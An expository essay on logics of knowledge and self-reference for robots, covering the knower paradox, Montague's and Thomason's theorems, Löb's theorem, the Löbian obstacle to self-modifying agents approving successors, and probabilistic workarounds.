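Fan applies the same remedy to a better-known argument by Frederic Fitch, in which "every truth is known" follows from "every truth can be known". If p is true and the robot doesn't know it, then "p, and the robot does not know p" is also true. But the robot can't know this, because it would have to know p while not knowing p. So if there is a truth that the robot doesn't know, there is also one that it can't know.

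The robot can still know the general statement ∃p(p ∧ ¬Kp), "There is a truth that I do not know." The robot with the half-hidden floor knows this because in both of its possible worlds there is a truth about the white block that it doesn't know.

### Ann, Bob and an assumption that nobody can make

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler present a paradox about two agents with beliefs about each other. Informally, they say, the following is impossible: Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

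An agent's assumption is its strongest belief, the one from which all its other beliefs follow. Levesque's "only knowing" operator expresses the same idea for one agent. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Does she believe that his assumption is wrong? *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) reasons through the case in which she does. What she thinks Bob assumes is then true, so she must take his assumption to be right, and the answer has to be "no". But if she doesn't believe it, what she thinks Bob assumes is false, so she ought to believe that his assumption is wrong.

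This informal version relies on Ann knowing what she believes. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) gives a short proof that doesn't. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible, and in each of his, Bob considers some of Ann's possible. Ann *believes* something about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. Bob *assumes* something about Ann if the states of hers that he considers possible are exactly those in which it is true.

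Let D be true of Ann's state x if Bob has ruled out x in every state of his that Ann considers possible in x. That is, when Ann is in x, she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Suppose there is a state x₀ in which Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes D.

- **If D is true of x₀**, take a state of Bob's that Ann considers possible. In it, Bob considers every state with D possible, including x₀. But since D is true of x₀, he has ruled x₀ out.
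- **If D is not true of x₀**, then in some state that Ann considers possible, Bob considers x₀ possible. But he considers only states with D possible, so D is true of x₀.

Both cases end in a contradiction, so no model contains such a state. Either Bob has no state in which he assumes D, or Ann has none in which she believes that he does. Adding states doesn't help, because the definition of D then applies to the enlarged model.

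Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that in any model whose agents can use the language we use to describe it, there will always be statements that the agents can consider but not assume. A designer therefore can't give two robots a model of each other that contains, for everything the model's first-order language can express, a state in which a robot assumes exactly that.

Although no sentence in the proof names itself, Abramsky and Zvesper show that the proof reduces to a one-agent argument by the mathematician William Lawvere, which also yields Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. They extend the proof to chains in which one agent believes that a second believes that a third assumes something. The contradiction depends on the word "not" in D. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a model in which agents can assume everything expressible without negation,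 but a robot limited to that language couldn't think that anyone was wrong.

### One set for many sentences

The embedding inherits logical omniscience from possible worlds. "Lift 4 is working" and "Lift 4 is working, and there are infinitely many primes" are represented by the same set of worlds, and B is a function on sets of worlds, so it gives the same result for both. A robot that believes the first therefore also believes the second, even if it has no word for prime numbers.

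Quantifiers over propositions make this worse. The sentence "There is a theorem of arithmetic that I do not believe" is surely true of every robot. But if a theorem is a proposition that is true in all worlds, there is only one theorem, the set of all worlds, and every agent believes it, so the sentence is false in every model. The logic also miscounts a robot's beliefs, because it counts sets of worlds rather than the sentences the robot stores.

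Benzmüller and Paulson say their earlier proposal for full higher-order modal logic doesn't yet handle such distinctions, and they suggest looking at models of higher-order logic in which equivalent propositions can differ. Another approach is to let the quantifier range over sentences.

### Something I have not thought of

A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help, but can't say which things. Halpern and Rêgo designed their logic for knowledge of this kind. It builds on an earlier logic by Ronald Fagin and Halpern with three operators for each agent:

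- K is *implicit knowledge*, the usual possible-worlds kind.
- A is *awareness*. In each world the agent has a list of the sentences it is aware of, and Aφ is true if φ is on the list.
- X is *explicit knowledge*, which requires both: Xφ is true if Kφ and Aφ are.

Halpern and Rêgo add a variable x that stands for a sentence, so "I know that there is something I am unaware of" can be written as X∃x¬Ax. Equivalent sentences cause no trouble, because one may be on the list and the other not. The quantifier covers only sentences without quantifiers. Otherwise, "every x is true" would be one of its own instances, and checking whether it is true would never end.

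In their example, an investor and a fund broker both know that the NASDAQ index will probably rise. The broker also knows that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's list doesn't include that sentence, but it does include "There is something that the broker is aware of and I am not." That second sentence is true in the only world of the model, so the investor explicitly knows it without having any particular sentence in mind.

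Moving the quantifier outside, as in ∃xX¬Ax, would require the investor to know of a particular sentence that he is unaware of it. That is impossible under the common assumption that an agent is aware of a sentence if and only if it is aware of every basic sentence in it. To know "I am not aware that Amazon will announce an increase", the investor would have to be aware of the announcement. But the same assumption makes every agent aware of the sentence "There is something I am unaware of", because this contains no basic sentences. Halpern and Rêgo find that unreasonable for many applications and offer a weaker assumption. Even without awareness, no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence of their language is valid when there are two or more agents.

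The first version also had a serious flaw, which Halpern and Rêgo (2009) correct in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*. An agent always knew whether it was unaware of something. Suppose the hospital robot has words for five kinds of fault and wonders whether there is a sixth. On the usual assumption that agents know what they are aware of, its list of words is the same in every world it considers possible. In the first version, the language was also the same in every world. The list therefore contains the whole language in all these worlds or in none of them, so the robot knows whether its list is complete.

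The revised logic gives each world its own language. In one world that the robot considers possible, the language has words for five kinds of fault, and the robot has all five words. In another, the language has words for six. The robot's list is the same in both worlds but is complete only in the first, so the robot doesn't know whether it has thought of everything. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung independently found the same flaw and solution, but their quantifiers range over individuals, so their logic describes a robot that is unaware of some objects rather than, as in Halpern and Rêgo's, some sentences.

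The word "relevant" would need its own operator. As a partial substitute, the logic lets the robot know that a nurse knows something the robot is unaware of: X₁∃x(¬A₁x ∧ K₂x), where 1 is the robot and 2 is the nurse. This gives the robot a reason to ask her. If she answers with a word the robot doesn't have, its language has to expand, and Halpern and Rêgo leave open how to model that.

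## Sentences that refer to themselves

If we let Halpern and Rêgo's quantifier range over all sentences, including those that contain quantifiers, a robot can form sentences about everything it knows, and it may know those sentences too. This makes the language very expressive, but also inconsistent under the usual assumptions about knowledge.

### "Knows" as an operator and as a predicate

In the predicate treatment, K applies to the name of a sentence. If ⌜φ⌝ is the name of φ, then K⌜On(white, floor)⌝ means that the robot knows the white block is on the floor. A variable can stand wherever a name can, so Kx is well formed, which it is not when K is an operator. "All" and "some" can therefore range over what the robot knows.

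Bolander illustrates the gain with three software agents. Bill and Sue search the internet for information on cool jazz and report to Ole. Ole learns that Bill has visited every site that Sue visited, and concludes that Bill knows whatever Sue knows on the subject:

∀x(About(x, cool jazz) ∧ K_Sue x → K_Bill x)

Ole therefore needs to question only Bill and can give Sue another task. Quantifiers over propositions can express "Bill knows everything Sue knows". But if a proposition is a set of worlds, they cannot express "Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz", because whether something is about cool jazz depends here on the words in a sentence, and a set of worlds contains no words.

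Common knowledge is another example. Operator logics need an extra operator, C, to express it, but a logic that treats knowledge as a predicate can express it in one sentence: for every sentence x and every agent y in the group, if x consists of p preceded by any number of phrases of the form "agent i knows that", then y knows x.

Any sentence with K operators has a counterpart in the predicate treatment, but *de re* knowledge is harder to express. In ∃x K⌜x is the combination⌝, the quantifier can't bind the x inside the quotation marks, because that x is only a letter in a quoted expression. The formula therefore doesn't mean that there is a number the robot knows to be the combination. One remedy is to give K an extra argument for the number, as in K(⌜x is the combination⌝, x).

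### Knowing nothing about the striped block

A robot that has just heard of a striped block ought to be able to know the sentence φ: "For every sentence x, if x is about the striped block, the robot does not know x." Bolander shows that the robot then contradicts itself if a sentence counts as being about the block whenever it contains the block's name.

1. The robot knows φ.
2. By axiom T, whatever the robot knows is true, so φ is true.
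3. The block's name occurs in φ, so φ is about the striped block.
4. By lines 2 and 3, the robot does not know φ, which contradicts line 1.

The sentence φ is useful because it gives the robot a reason to ask where the block is, and nobody wrote it to create a paradox. A better definition of "about" removes the problem. For example, a designer could count a sentence as being about the block only if it doesn't mention knowledge, so φ would be about the robot's knowledge instead. But other self-referential sentences exist however we define "about".

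### Building "the robot does not know this sentence"

A language that contains arithmetic can use numbers as names for its own sentences. Each symbol gets a number, and a string of symbols gets the product of successive primes raised to those numbers. In Bolander's coding, "¬" has the number 9 and "(" has the number 3, so the string "¬(" has the number 2⁹ × 3³ = 13,824. The numbers for whole sentences are enormous, but each sentence has exactly one.

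The language also needs some axioms of arithmetic. A weak theory called Robinson's Q is sufficient, because for any function a program can compute, Q has a formula that describes it and can prove its particular values. The **diagonal lemma** states that for every formula γ(x) whose only free variable is x, there is a sentence β such that Q proves

β ↔ γ(⌜β⌝)

We can construct β in four steps.

1. Let d be the function that takes the number of a formula with a free variable, puts the formula's own name in place of that variable, and returns the number of the result. A program can compute d, so Q has a formula D(x, y) that means "d(x) is y".
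2. Let α(x) be ∀y(D(x, y) → γ(y)), which means "the result of applying d to x has property γ".
3. Let β be α(⌜α⌝), the sentence we get by putting α's own name in place of x.
4. Then β means "the result of applying d to α has property γ". But that result is β, by the definition of d. So β is true exactly when β has property γ.

If we choose ¬Kx for γ(x), the lemma gives a sentence β for which Q proves β ↔ ¬K⌜β⌝. We can read β as "the robot does not know this sentence". β contains no word for "this", so a designer can't exclude it by leaving such words out of the language. From here on, Kβ is short for K⌜β⌝.

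### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox in 1960. With the sentence β, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose the robot knows β.
2. What the robot knows is true, so β is true.
3. Since β ↔ ¬Kβ, the robot does not know β. This contradicts line 1, so the supposition was wrong: ¬Kβ.
4. By the same equivalence, β is true.
5. The robot can follow this argument too. It knows that if it knows β, then β is true. It knows the equivalence, which is a theorem of arithmetic, and it knows whatever follows from what it knows.
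6. The robot therefore knows β, which contradicts line 3.

The first four lines are harmless. They show that this robot cannot know a certain truth, although another robot can know it without contradiction. The problem comes from line 5, where the robot can follow the proof.

### Which assumptions conflict

Montague's theorem of 1963 states the assumptions behind this argument. Richmond Thomason's theorem of 1980 drops the assumption that what the agent knows is true, so it applies to belief. Bolander adds a theorem about perfect introspection, the combination of axioms 4 and 5. The table gives Bolander's versions of all three theorems, which assume slightly more knowledge of arithmetic than Montague did. Each column lists assumptions that are jointly inconsistent with Q if they hold for all sentences φ and ψ. For belief, K means "believes".

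| Assumption | In symbols | Montague | Thomason | Perfect introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom T | Kφ → φ | ✓ | | |
| Trust: the robot knows each instance of axiom T. | K(Kφ → φ) | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Arithmetic: it knows whatever Q proves, including the laws of logic. | Kφ, if Q proves φ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Closure: it knows what follows from its knowledge. | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Consistency | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | | ✓ | ✓ |
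| Axiom 4 | Kφ → KKφ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Axiom 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | | | ✓ |

Thomason's theorem concerns a robot that trusts its beliefs, whether or not they are true. Let β now be "I do not believe this sentence."

1. By trust, arithmetic and closure, the robot works through the knower paradox in its own beliefs. It comes to believe that it does not believe β, and from this it concludes β. So it believes β.
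2. By axiom 4, it believes that it believes β.
3. It now believes both that it believes β and that it does not, which consistency forbids.

Without consistency, there would be no contradiction in the theory, but closure would lead the robot to believe every sentence whatsoever.

The proof for perfect introspection starts from the robot's attempt to find out whether it believes β.

1. Suppose it does. By arithmetic and closure, it believes that it does not believe β. By axiom 4, it believes that it does. Consistency forbids this, so the robot does not believe β.
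2. By axiom 5, it believes that it does not believe β.
3. From this it concludes β, so it believes β after all, which contradicts line 1.

This theorem also follows from Thomason's, because axiom 5, arithmetic and closure together imply trust, meaning that the robot believes "if I believe φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. If the robot believes φ, it can conclude the conditional from φ. If it does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 it believes that it does not, and it can conclude the conditional because it believes the first half is false.

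Arithmetic and closure appear in all three columns, and both are idealisations. If K stands for the sentences a robot has actually stored, closure is false, because at any moment the robot has drawn only finitely many conclusions. The theorems then don't apply to such a robot. But its designer also can't add closure to its knowledge base as an axiom, and without a replacement the robot can't work out what it knows or what another agent would conclude.

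### Why operators avoid the paradox

The diagonal lemma applies to formulas γ(x) in which x stands for a name. In an operator logic, K applies only to formulas, not to names, so ¬Kx is not a formula and the lemma gives no sentence β with β ↔ ¬Kβ. Adding arithmetic to the language doesn't change this as long as K remains an operator.

A model with a single world shows that the assumptions in the table are compatible when K is an operator. If the robot considers only the actual world possible, Kφ is true exactly when φ is, and every row of the table holds. If K is a predicate instead, the schema Kφ ↔ φ is contradictory by itself, because it gives Kβ ↔ β while the lemma gives β ↔ ¬Kβ. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language of this kind cannot contain its own truth predicate.

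Bolander notes that several authors have derived the same contradictions in operator logics by adding ways to name sentences and substitute into them. The core grammar of DCEC\* has no such names, so these proofs don't apply to it. For the same reason, it can't express "I know nothing about the striped block" in the general form. Quantifiers over propositions recover some of this generality without a contradiction. Prior's theorem, for example, only rules out certain combinations of beliefs.

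### Restricting the axioms

One can also keep the predicate and apply the axioms to fewer sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque did this in 1988 with a class they called the regular sentences. Bolander gives a slightly simplified definition:

- Any atomic formula without K is regular.
- Combining regular formulas with "and", "not" and "all" gives regular formulas.
- If φ is regular, so is K⌜φ⌝.

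K may therefore apply to the name of a particular regular sentence, but never to a variable. "The robot knows that it does not know that the striped block is on the white one" is regular. The knower sentence has the form ∀y(D(⌜α⌝, y) → ¬Ky), so it isn't regular, because K applies to the variable y. Des Rivières and Levesque proved that Montague's assumptions are consistent if they apply only to regular sentences, and that the same is true of Thomason's.

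Restricting the axioms to regular sentences gives up nearly everything that the predicate was for. Every regular sentence corresponds to a sentence with operators, and the proof works by translating a modal logic. Ole can still store the sentence about Bill, Sue and cool jazz, but if he knows it, axiom T doesn't let him conclude that it is true, because the sentence applies K to a variable and so is not regular.

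Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus widened the class in 1998 by adding special variables for sentences, a predicate P that picks out sentences, and a predicate T that picks out true ones. The wider class includes "the system says only what it takes to be true", which quantifies over everything the system says. The notation is cumbersome because K must apply to the name of "T(X)" and take the value of X in an extra argument place.

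A more serious objection, from Bolander, is that no axiom in the theorem requires P to pick out anything. If P is empty, every sentence of the form "for all X, if P(X), then …" is trivially true, and the consistency result follows almost immediately from the earlier one. Morreau and Kraus do not use an empty P in their own model, so their construction shows more than the theorem they stated.

### Arrows between sentences

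Bolander's own repair tries to remove only the sentences that cause trouble. He uses the arrows from his test for self-reference, with an arrow from an "all" sentence to each of its instances. Let φ be "for every x, if D(x), then the robot does not know x", where D picks out φ and nothing else. The arrows run:

- from φ to its instance "if D(φ), then the robot does not know φ"
- from that instance to "D(φ)", where the arrows stop, and to "the robot does not know φ"
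- from "the robot does not know φ" to "the robot knows φ"
- from "the robot knows φ" back to φ

A loop suggests that a sentence may be paradoxical but doesn't prove it. "This sentence is not true" and "This sentence is true" have the same graph, a single point with an arrow to itself. The first can't consistently be true or false, whereas the second can be either.

The absence of loops doesn't guarantee consistency either. In a paradox by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, each sentence in an infinite list means that all the later ones are untrue. The arrows only lead forward, yet the sentences can't consistently be assigned truth values. But if every path of arrows ends, the truth values of the sentences at the ends don't depend on other sentences, and we can work backwards from them to all the others.

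This test would reject too much if we applied it to the words alone. "Bill knows everything Sue knows" has an instance about itself, so it lies on a loop. Bolander therefore looks at which sentences a given sentence's truth depends on. He points out that whether the sentence about Bill's greater knowledge of cool jazz is self-referential depends on how we define "about". If "about cool jazz" excludes sentences that mention knowledge, the instance about the sentence itself is true whatever Bill and Sue know, and the loop is harmless.

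His two main theorems use dependency graphs to extend des Rivières and Levesque's result to larger classes of sentences. This recovers some of the strong introspection that the regular sentences exclude, and the logic stays classical. But the designer must define predicates such as "about" carefully enough to keep useful sentences inside the permitted class.

### Sentences without a truth value

In 1975, the philosopher Saul Kripke proposed leaving some sentences without a truth value. We first give truth values to sentences that don't contain the word "true", based on the facts. If "the door is shut" is true, then "'the door is shut' is true" becomes true at the next stage, and so on. "This sentence is not true" never gets a value, because it would need to have one already.

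The same construction works for a robot that knows every plain fact, if we let K hold of exactly the sentences that become true at some stage. The knower sentence β never becomes true, so the robot does not know it. Axiom T, closure, consistency and axiom 4 all hold. Axiom 5 fails, because "the robot does not know β" never becomes true either. Trust and arithmetic also fail for some sentences. "β or not β" never gets a truth value, so the robot does not know every law of logic.

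Donald Perlis adapted Kripke's idea for artificial intelligence in 1985. He kept classical logic and weakened Tarski's schema instead. In his version, "φ is true" is equivalent to φ\*, which is φ with every "ψ is not true" replaced by "not-ψ is true". This usually makes no difference. For the liar sentence L, "L is not true", the weakened schema yields only that L is true if and only if not-L is true, which is not a contradiction.

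If we add that a sentence and its negation are never both true, it follows that L is not true. That is what L means, so the robot asserts L and also asserts that L is not true. This is consistent because "true" in Perlis's logic no longer applies to everything the robot can prove, but it is awkward for a robot that is supposed to tell people only what is true.

### Intensional first-order logic for robots

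In *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption*, Majkić (2026) proposes combining names for sentences with four truth values: true, false, unknown and inconsistent. An abstraction operator turns a sentence into a term, and a predicate Know applies to that term. Most facts start as unknown. If a robot learns that a fact is true and later learns that it is false, the fact's value becomes inconsistent and stays that way. Negation swaps true and false and leaves the other two values unchanged.

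Majkić requires that Know⌜φ⌝, when it refers to the robot's own present knowledge, always have the same value as φ. Axiom T, axiom 4 and closure then hold, because an implication between two sentences with the same value is always true. The liar sentence L gets the value "inconsistent". Negation doesn't change that value, so the equivalence between L and "L is not true" holds.

The paper discusses the liar and not the theorems of Montague and Thomason, but its logic also avoids Montague's contradiction. If β also has the value "inconsistent", all four of Montague's assumptions hold, but the argument fails at line 3 of the knower paradox. That line uses the classical rule that a sentence which implies its own negation is false. Here β implies its own negation, but "not β" is only inconsistent, not true. Because the logic gives up this rule, robots that use it can't rely on proofs by contradiction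 whenever a sentence might be unknown or inconsistent.

If Know⌜φ⌝ always has the same value as φ, the logic also cannot distinguish knowledge from truth. The sentence "φ, and I do not know φ" can never be true, and neither can "There is a truth that I do not know." "True" here means roughly that the robot has recorded the sentence as true or can work it out from its records. If a stuck sensor makes the robot record an open door as shut, the robot "knows" that the door is shut.

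A stronger version of the liar, "This sentence does not have the value 'true'", causes a worse problem. The language has a constant for each truth value and a connective ⇔ that yields "true" if both sides have the same value and "false" otherwise. Majkić uses these to express "I do not know whether φ" as the claim that Know⌜φ⌝ has the value "unknown". Combined with the diagonal construction he uses for the liar, they also produce the stronger version.

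| If its value is | then what it claims is |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| unknown | true |
| inconsistent | true |

No truth value fits this sentence. Because Know⌜φ⌝ has the same value as φ, the sentence amounts to "I do not know this sentence to be true", so the knower paradox arises again in the new language. The published grammar does not seem to exclude the sentence. To exclude it, Majkić would have to restrict the connective ⇔, the constants or the diagonal construction.

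He leaves aside the possibility that a robot might derive paradoxes itself, and assumes that humans will enter them in advance with the value "inconsistent". The striped block example shows why that is risky, since the robot's designers would have had no reason to enter that sentence. The versions for robots that preceded the four-valued logic had only the values true and false, so they can't mark a paradox as inconsistent.

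### Whether robots need such sentences

In MIRI's interview, Bolander suggests that self-reference may matter more for the foundations of mathematics and theories of truth than for computational agents. His main evidence is that people can handle only a few levels of nested knowledge. A robot with a similar limit would fail at some puzzles but could still manage quite advanced social reasoning. His view somewhat surprises him, because in set theory he prefers an approach without such levels.

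The evidence about people concerns nesting, though, and the useful sentences that cause trouble often have very little of it. "I know nothing about the striped block" has only one or two levels, but it is dangerous because it quantifies over everything the robot knows. Bolander doesn't dismiss such sentences. He says he moved to propositional modal logic because he had become interested in how knowledge changes when agents act, and the framework suited to this was mostly propositional.

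He is probably right about the knower sentence itself. No delivery or rescue depends on whether a robot knows "I do not know this sentence", so a designer loses little by excluding it. A general statement of ignorance is more useful, but a robot can often use a narrower one, such as "I do not know where the striped block is", which an operator logic can express.

The paradoxes have affected practice mainly by giving researchers such as Bolander a reason to choose modal operators. That choice is harder to keep when a robot reasons about its own proofs. A proof is a sequence of formulas that a program can number and check, so "provable" is a predicate of named sentences. The diagonal lemma therefore applies to this predicate, and Löb's theorem, which is proved using the lemma, limits how far the robot can trust what it proves.

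## Trusting one's own proofs and predicting one's own choice

A robot that acts only on what it has proved seems to need little trust in itself. For example, it can prove that corridor 3 is clear and drive down it without proving anything about its proofs. It needs more trust when it has to approve conclusions that nobody has reached yet, such as those of a replacement that reasons in the same way. It could justify that trust by proving, for every sentence p, that if it proves p, then p is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent reasoner of this kind can prove this for every p.

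### Löb's theorem

Let T be the robot's proof system, and suppose it includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. Prov(p) means "T proves p".

**Löb's theorem:** if T proves Prov(p) → p, then T proves p.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* traces to a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays:

- **Condition 1:** if T proves p, then T proves Prov(p).
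- **Condition 2:** T proves Prov(p → q) → (Prov(p) → Prov(q)).
- **Condition 3:** T proves Prov(p) → Prov(Prov(p)).

Condition 2 is closure and condition 3 is axiom 4, with proof in place of knowledge.

Now suppose that T proves Prov(p) → p. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to Prov(L) → p. We can read L as "if this sentence is provable, then p". T then proves each of these lines:

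1. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → p). T proves that L implies Prov(L) → p, so this follows by conditions 1 and 2.
2. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(p)). This follows by condition 2.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(p). Condition 3 supplies the Prov(Prov(L)) that line 2 asks for.
4. Prov(L) → p. This follows from line 3 and our assumption.
5. L, because L is equivalent to line 4.
6. Prov(L), by condition 1.
7. p, from lines 4 and 6.

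T therefore proves "if T proves p, then p" only for sentences p that it also proves. When p is the false sentence 0 = 1, the conditional amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the argument to knowledge and belief, which gives another way to derive contradictions like Montague's and Thomason's. The standard logics satisfy the three conditions, so Löb's theorem holds once we add sentences that refer to themselves. Adding axiom T then makes every sentence provable. For belief, axiom D is enough, because it makes "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" a theorem, and 0 = 1 then follows by Löb's theorem.

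The paper proposes two logics that avoid this, and concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for reflective agents. That conclusion is right only for agents whose language contains such sentences, and the core of DCEC\* contains none.

### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied the theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose robot 7 performs an act only if T proves that the act is permissible. The hospital wants to replace robot 7 with robot 8, which is faster but uses T in the same way. Switching on robot 8 is itself an act, so robot 7 must first prove that whatever robot 8 does will be permissible.

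Robot 7 can easily prove that robot 8 will do an act b only if T proves that b is permissible. To conclude that b *is* permissible, robot 7 also needs the conditional "if T proves that b is permissible, then b is permissible". If b is switching off the ventilator of a patient who needs it, then by Löb's theorem T proves this conditional only if T also proves that switching off the ventilator is permissible. To approve robot 8's acts in general, robot 7 would need T to prove the conditional for every act, and T would then prove that every act is permissible.

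Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents much like themselves, because the design then repeats like a pattern of tiles. The difficulty of giving this approval is known as the Löbian obstacle. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, robot 7 has to affirm in advance every judgement that robot 8 might make, which is harder than accepting one particular judgement. A robot that wants to rewrite its own program has the same problem, and it can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

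*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether such proofs matter in practice, since successful AI systems rely on statistical learning. It argues that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is correct for corridors and doors, because a proof that starts from a stuck sensor's reading is no more reliable than the reading. But whether a program can ever send a certain command to a motor is close to a question of pure mathematics. Engineers do settle such questions by proof, and robot 7 would need proofs of this kind about robot 8's software.

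### Weaker successors and fixed checkers

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T plus every sentence of the form "if T proves p, then p". A robot that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. Similarly, T₂ is T₁ plus every sentence of the form "if T₁ proves p, then p", and so on. A robot that starts with T₅ can approve one with T₄, which can approve one with T₃, but each generation can prove less than its predecessor. After five replacements, the robot uses only T and can't approve a successor that also uses T.

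Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

Engineers can also restrict what a successor may change. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. It could require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and also check, symbol by symbol, that the replacement mechanism is unchanged. Engineers then have to verify the mechanism only once, but nobody can ever improve it or the proof checker it contains.

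The theorem prover Milawa allows its proof checker to be replaced. It accepts a new checker if it has a proof that the old one could prove everything the new one proves. It does not need a proof that those things are true. Robot 7 has already established that robot 8 does only what T can prove permissible, so it could approve robot 8 by a similar test. The obstacle arises only if the designer wants robot 7 to prove that the acts are permissible, and not merely that they pass its own test. A designer who trusts T has little reason to require that proof, but without it the robot has no argument of its own that the test is a good one.

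### Reflection in a higher-order prover

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the missing principle, "if φ is provable, then φ", in HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic. They work with two copies of the logic. The outer copy is the one in which they prove theorems, and the inner copy is a description of the same logic inside it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model of it. Kumar and others had already proved this soundness theorem in earlier work.
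2. For a given sentence φ, the software builds one particular model in which the inner copy of φ means the same as φ does outside.
3. So if the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true in that model, and therefore true outside it.

This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the outer logic makes an extra assumption, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an uncountable size that can't be reached from smaller sizes, either by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by uniting fewer than that many smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but HOL can't prove it. The principle holds even when φ is false, in which case it means that the inner logic doesn't prove φ.

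The proof of φ in the inner logic can't use the assumption about the cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar's basic principle therefore works for one replacement but can't be repeated. If the inner proof assumes one such cardinal, the outer proof has to assume two, one larger than the other. In general, n cardinals in the inner proof require n + 1 in the outer proof, which looks like the descending series again.

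They get round this by counting replacements as well as cardinals, with a technique called model polymorphism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of the operating system, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before the system installs version v, it demands a proof of this sentence:

for every t, if there are t nested cardinals, then Safe(t, v)

Suppose we assume three nested cardinals to show that the first version is safe for three updates. After one update, the new version has to be safe for only two more. Its proof may assume two cardinals, and our three are enough to show that what it proves is true. Each update reduces both the number of cardinals available and the number of updates remaining by one. The first version therefore meets the same requirement that it imposes on its successor, and the successor can impose it on the next version.

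To guarantee safety for any number of updates, the engineers have to assume that for every t, there are t nested cardinals. This follows from a much stronger assumption, that a Mahlo cardinal exists. The software has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script. Fallenstein and Kumar left its application to an actual self-modifying system for future work.

### Trust with probabilities

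Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of its successor's judgement doesn't have to prove that the judgement is correct. But an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly faces another paradox, which arises from the sentence H, "My probability for H is less than one half."

- If the agent's probability for H is 0.3, it knows that this is less than one half. It is then certain of H, so its probability is 1.
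- If the probability is 0.5 or more, the agent knows that it is not less than one half. It is then certain that H is false, so its probability is 0.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that the contradiction disappears if the agent can know its own probabilities to any degree of accuracy but not exactly. Its probability for H is then exactly one half. The agent is certain that this value lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between any closer limits on either side of one half, but can't tell whether it is below one half.

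Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable in principle. It treats probabilities as prices at which traders can bet on sentences, and it adjusts the prices so that no efficient trading strategy can exploit them without limit. Such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be above 90 per cent, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90 per cent. The exact theorem blurs the threshold to avoid sentences like H that depend on a precise value. The theorem applies only in the long run, and the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything.

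Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, apply probabilities to the problem of successors. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. The paper proves two kinds of result, both assuming that payoffs depend on an agent's behaviour and not on how it thinks.

An agent that selects its responses to all possible situations at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. In their more interesting result, the agent chooses each response separately. It doesn't know what it will choose later, but it knows the rule it will use, and it still sees no advantage in modifying itself.

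That result depends on strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the agent must estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They expect that even the improved theorems they hope for will be "woefully unrealistic".

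### Five dollars or ten

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that reasons about a choice it is making now. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* describes an agent that can take either 5 dollars or 10. It searches for a proof that taking the 5 is better, takes the 5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the 10. One would expect the search to fail.

Suppose that the agent's proof system includes a description of its own program, and let F be the sentence "If I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get nothing." The agent can reason as follows:

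1. Suppose that F is provable.
2. Then I will find the proof and take the 5.
3. So I get 5 dollars, and the first half of F is true.
4. I don't take the 10. A conditional with a false first half is true, so "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true as well.
5. So if F is provable, F is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, F is provable.

The agent finds the proof of F and takes the 5. Real programs have to stop searching at some point, but a version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with limited resources, so limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem if the limit is high enough.

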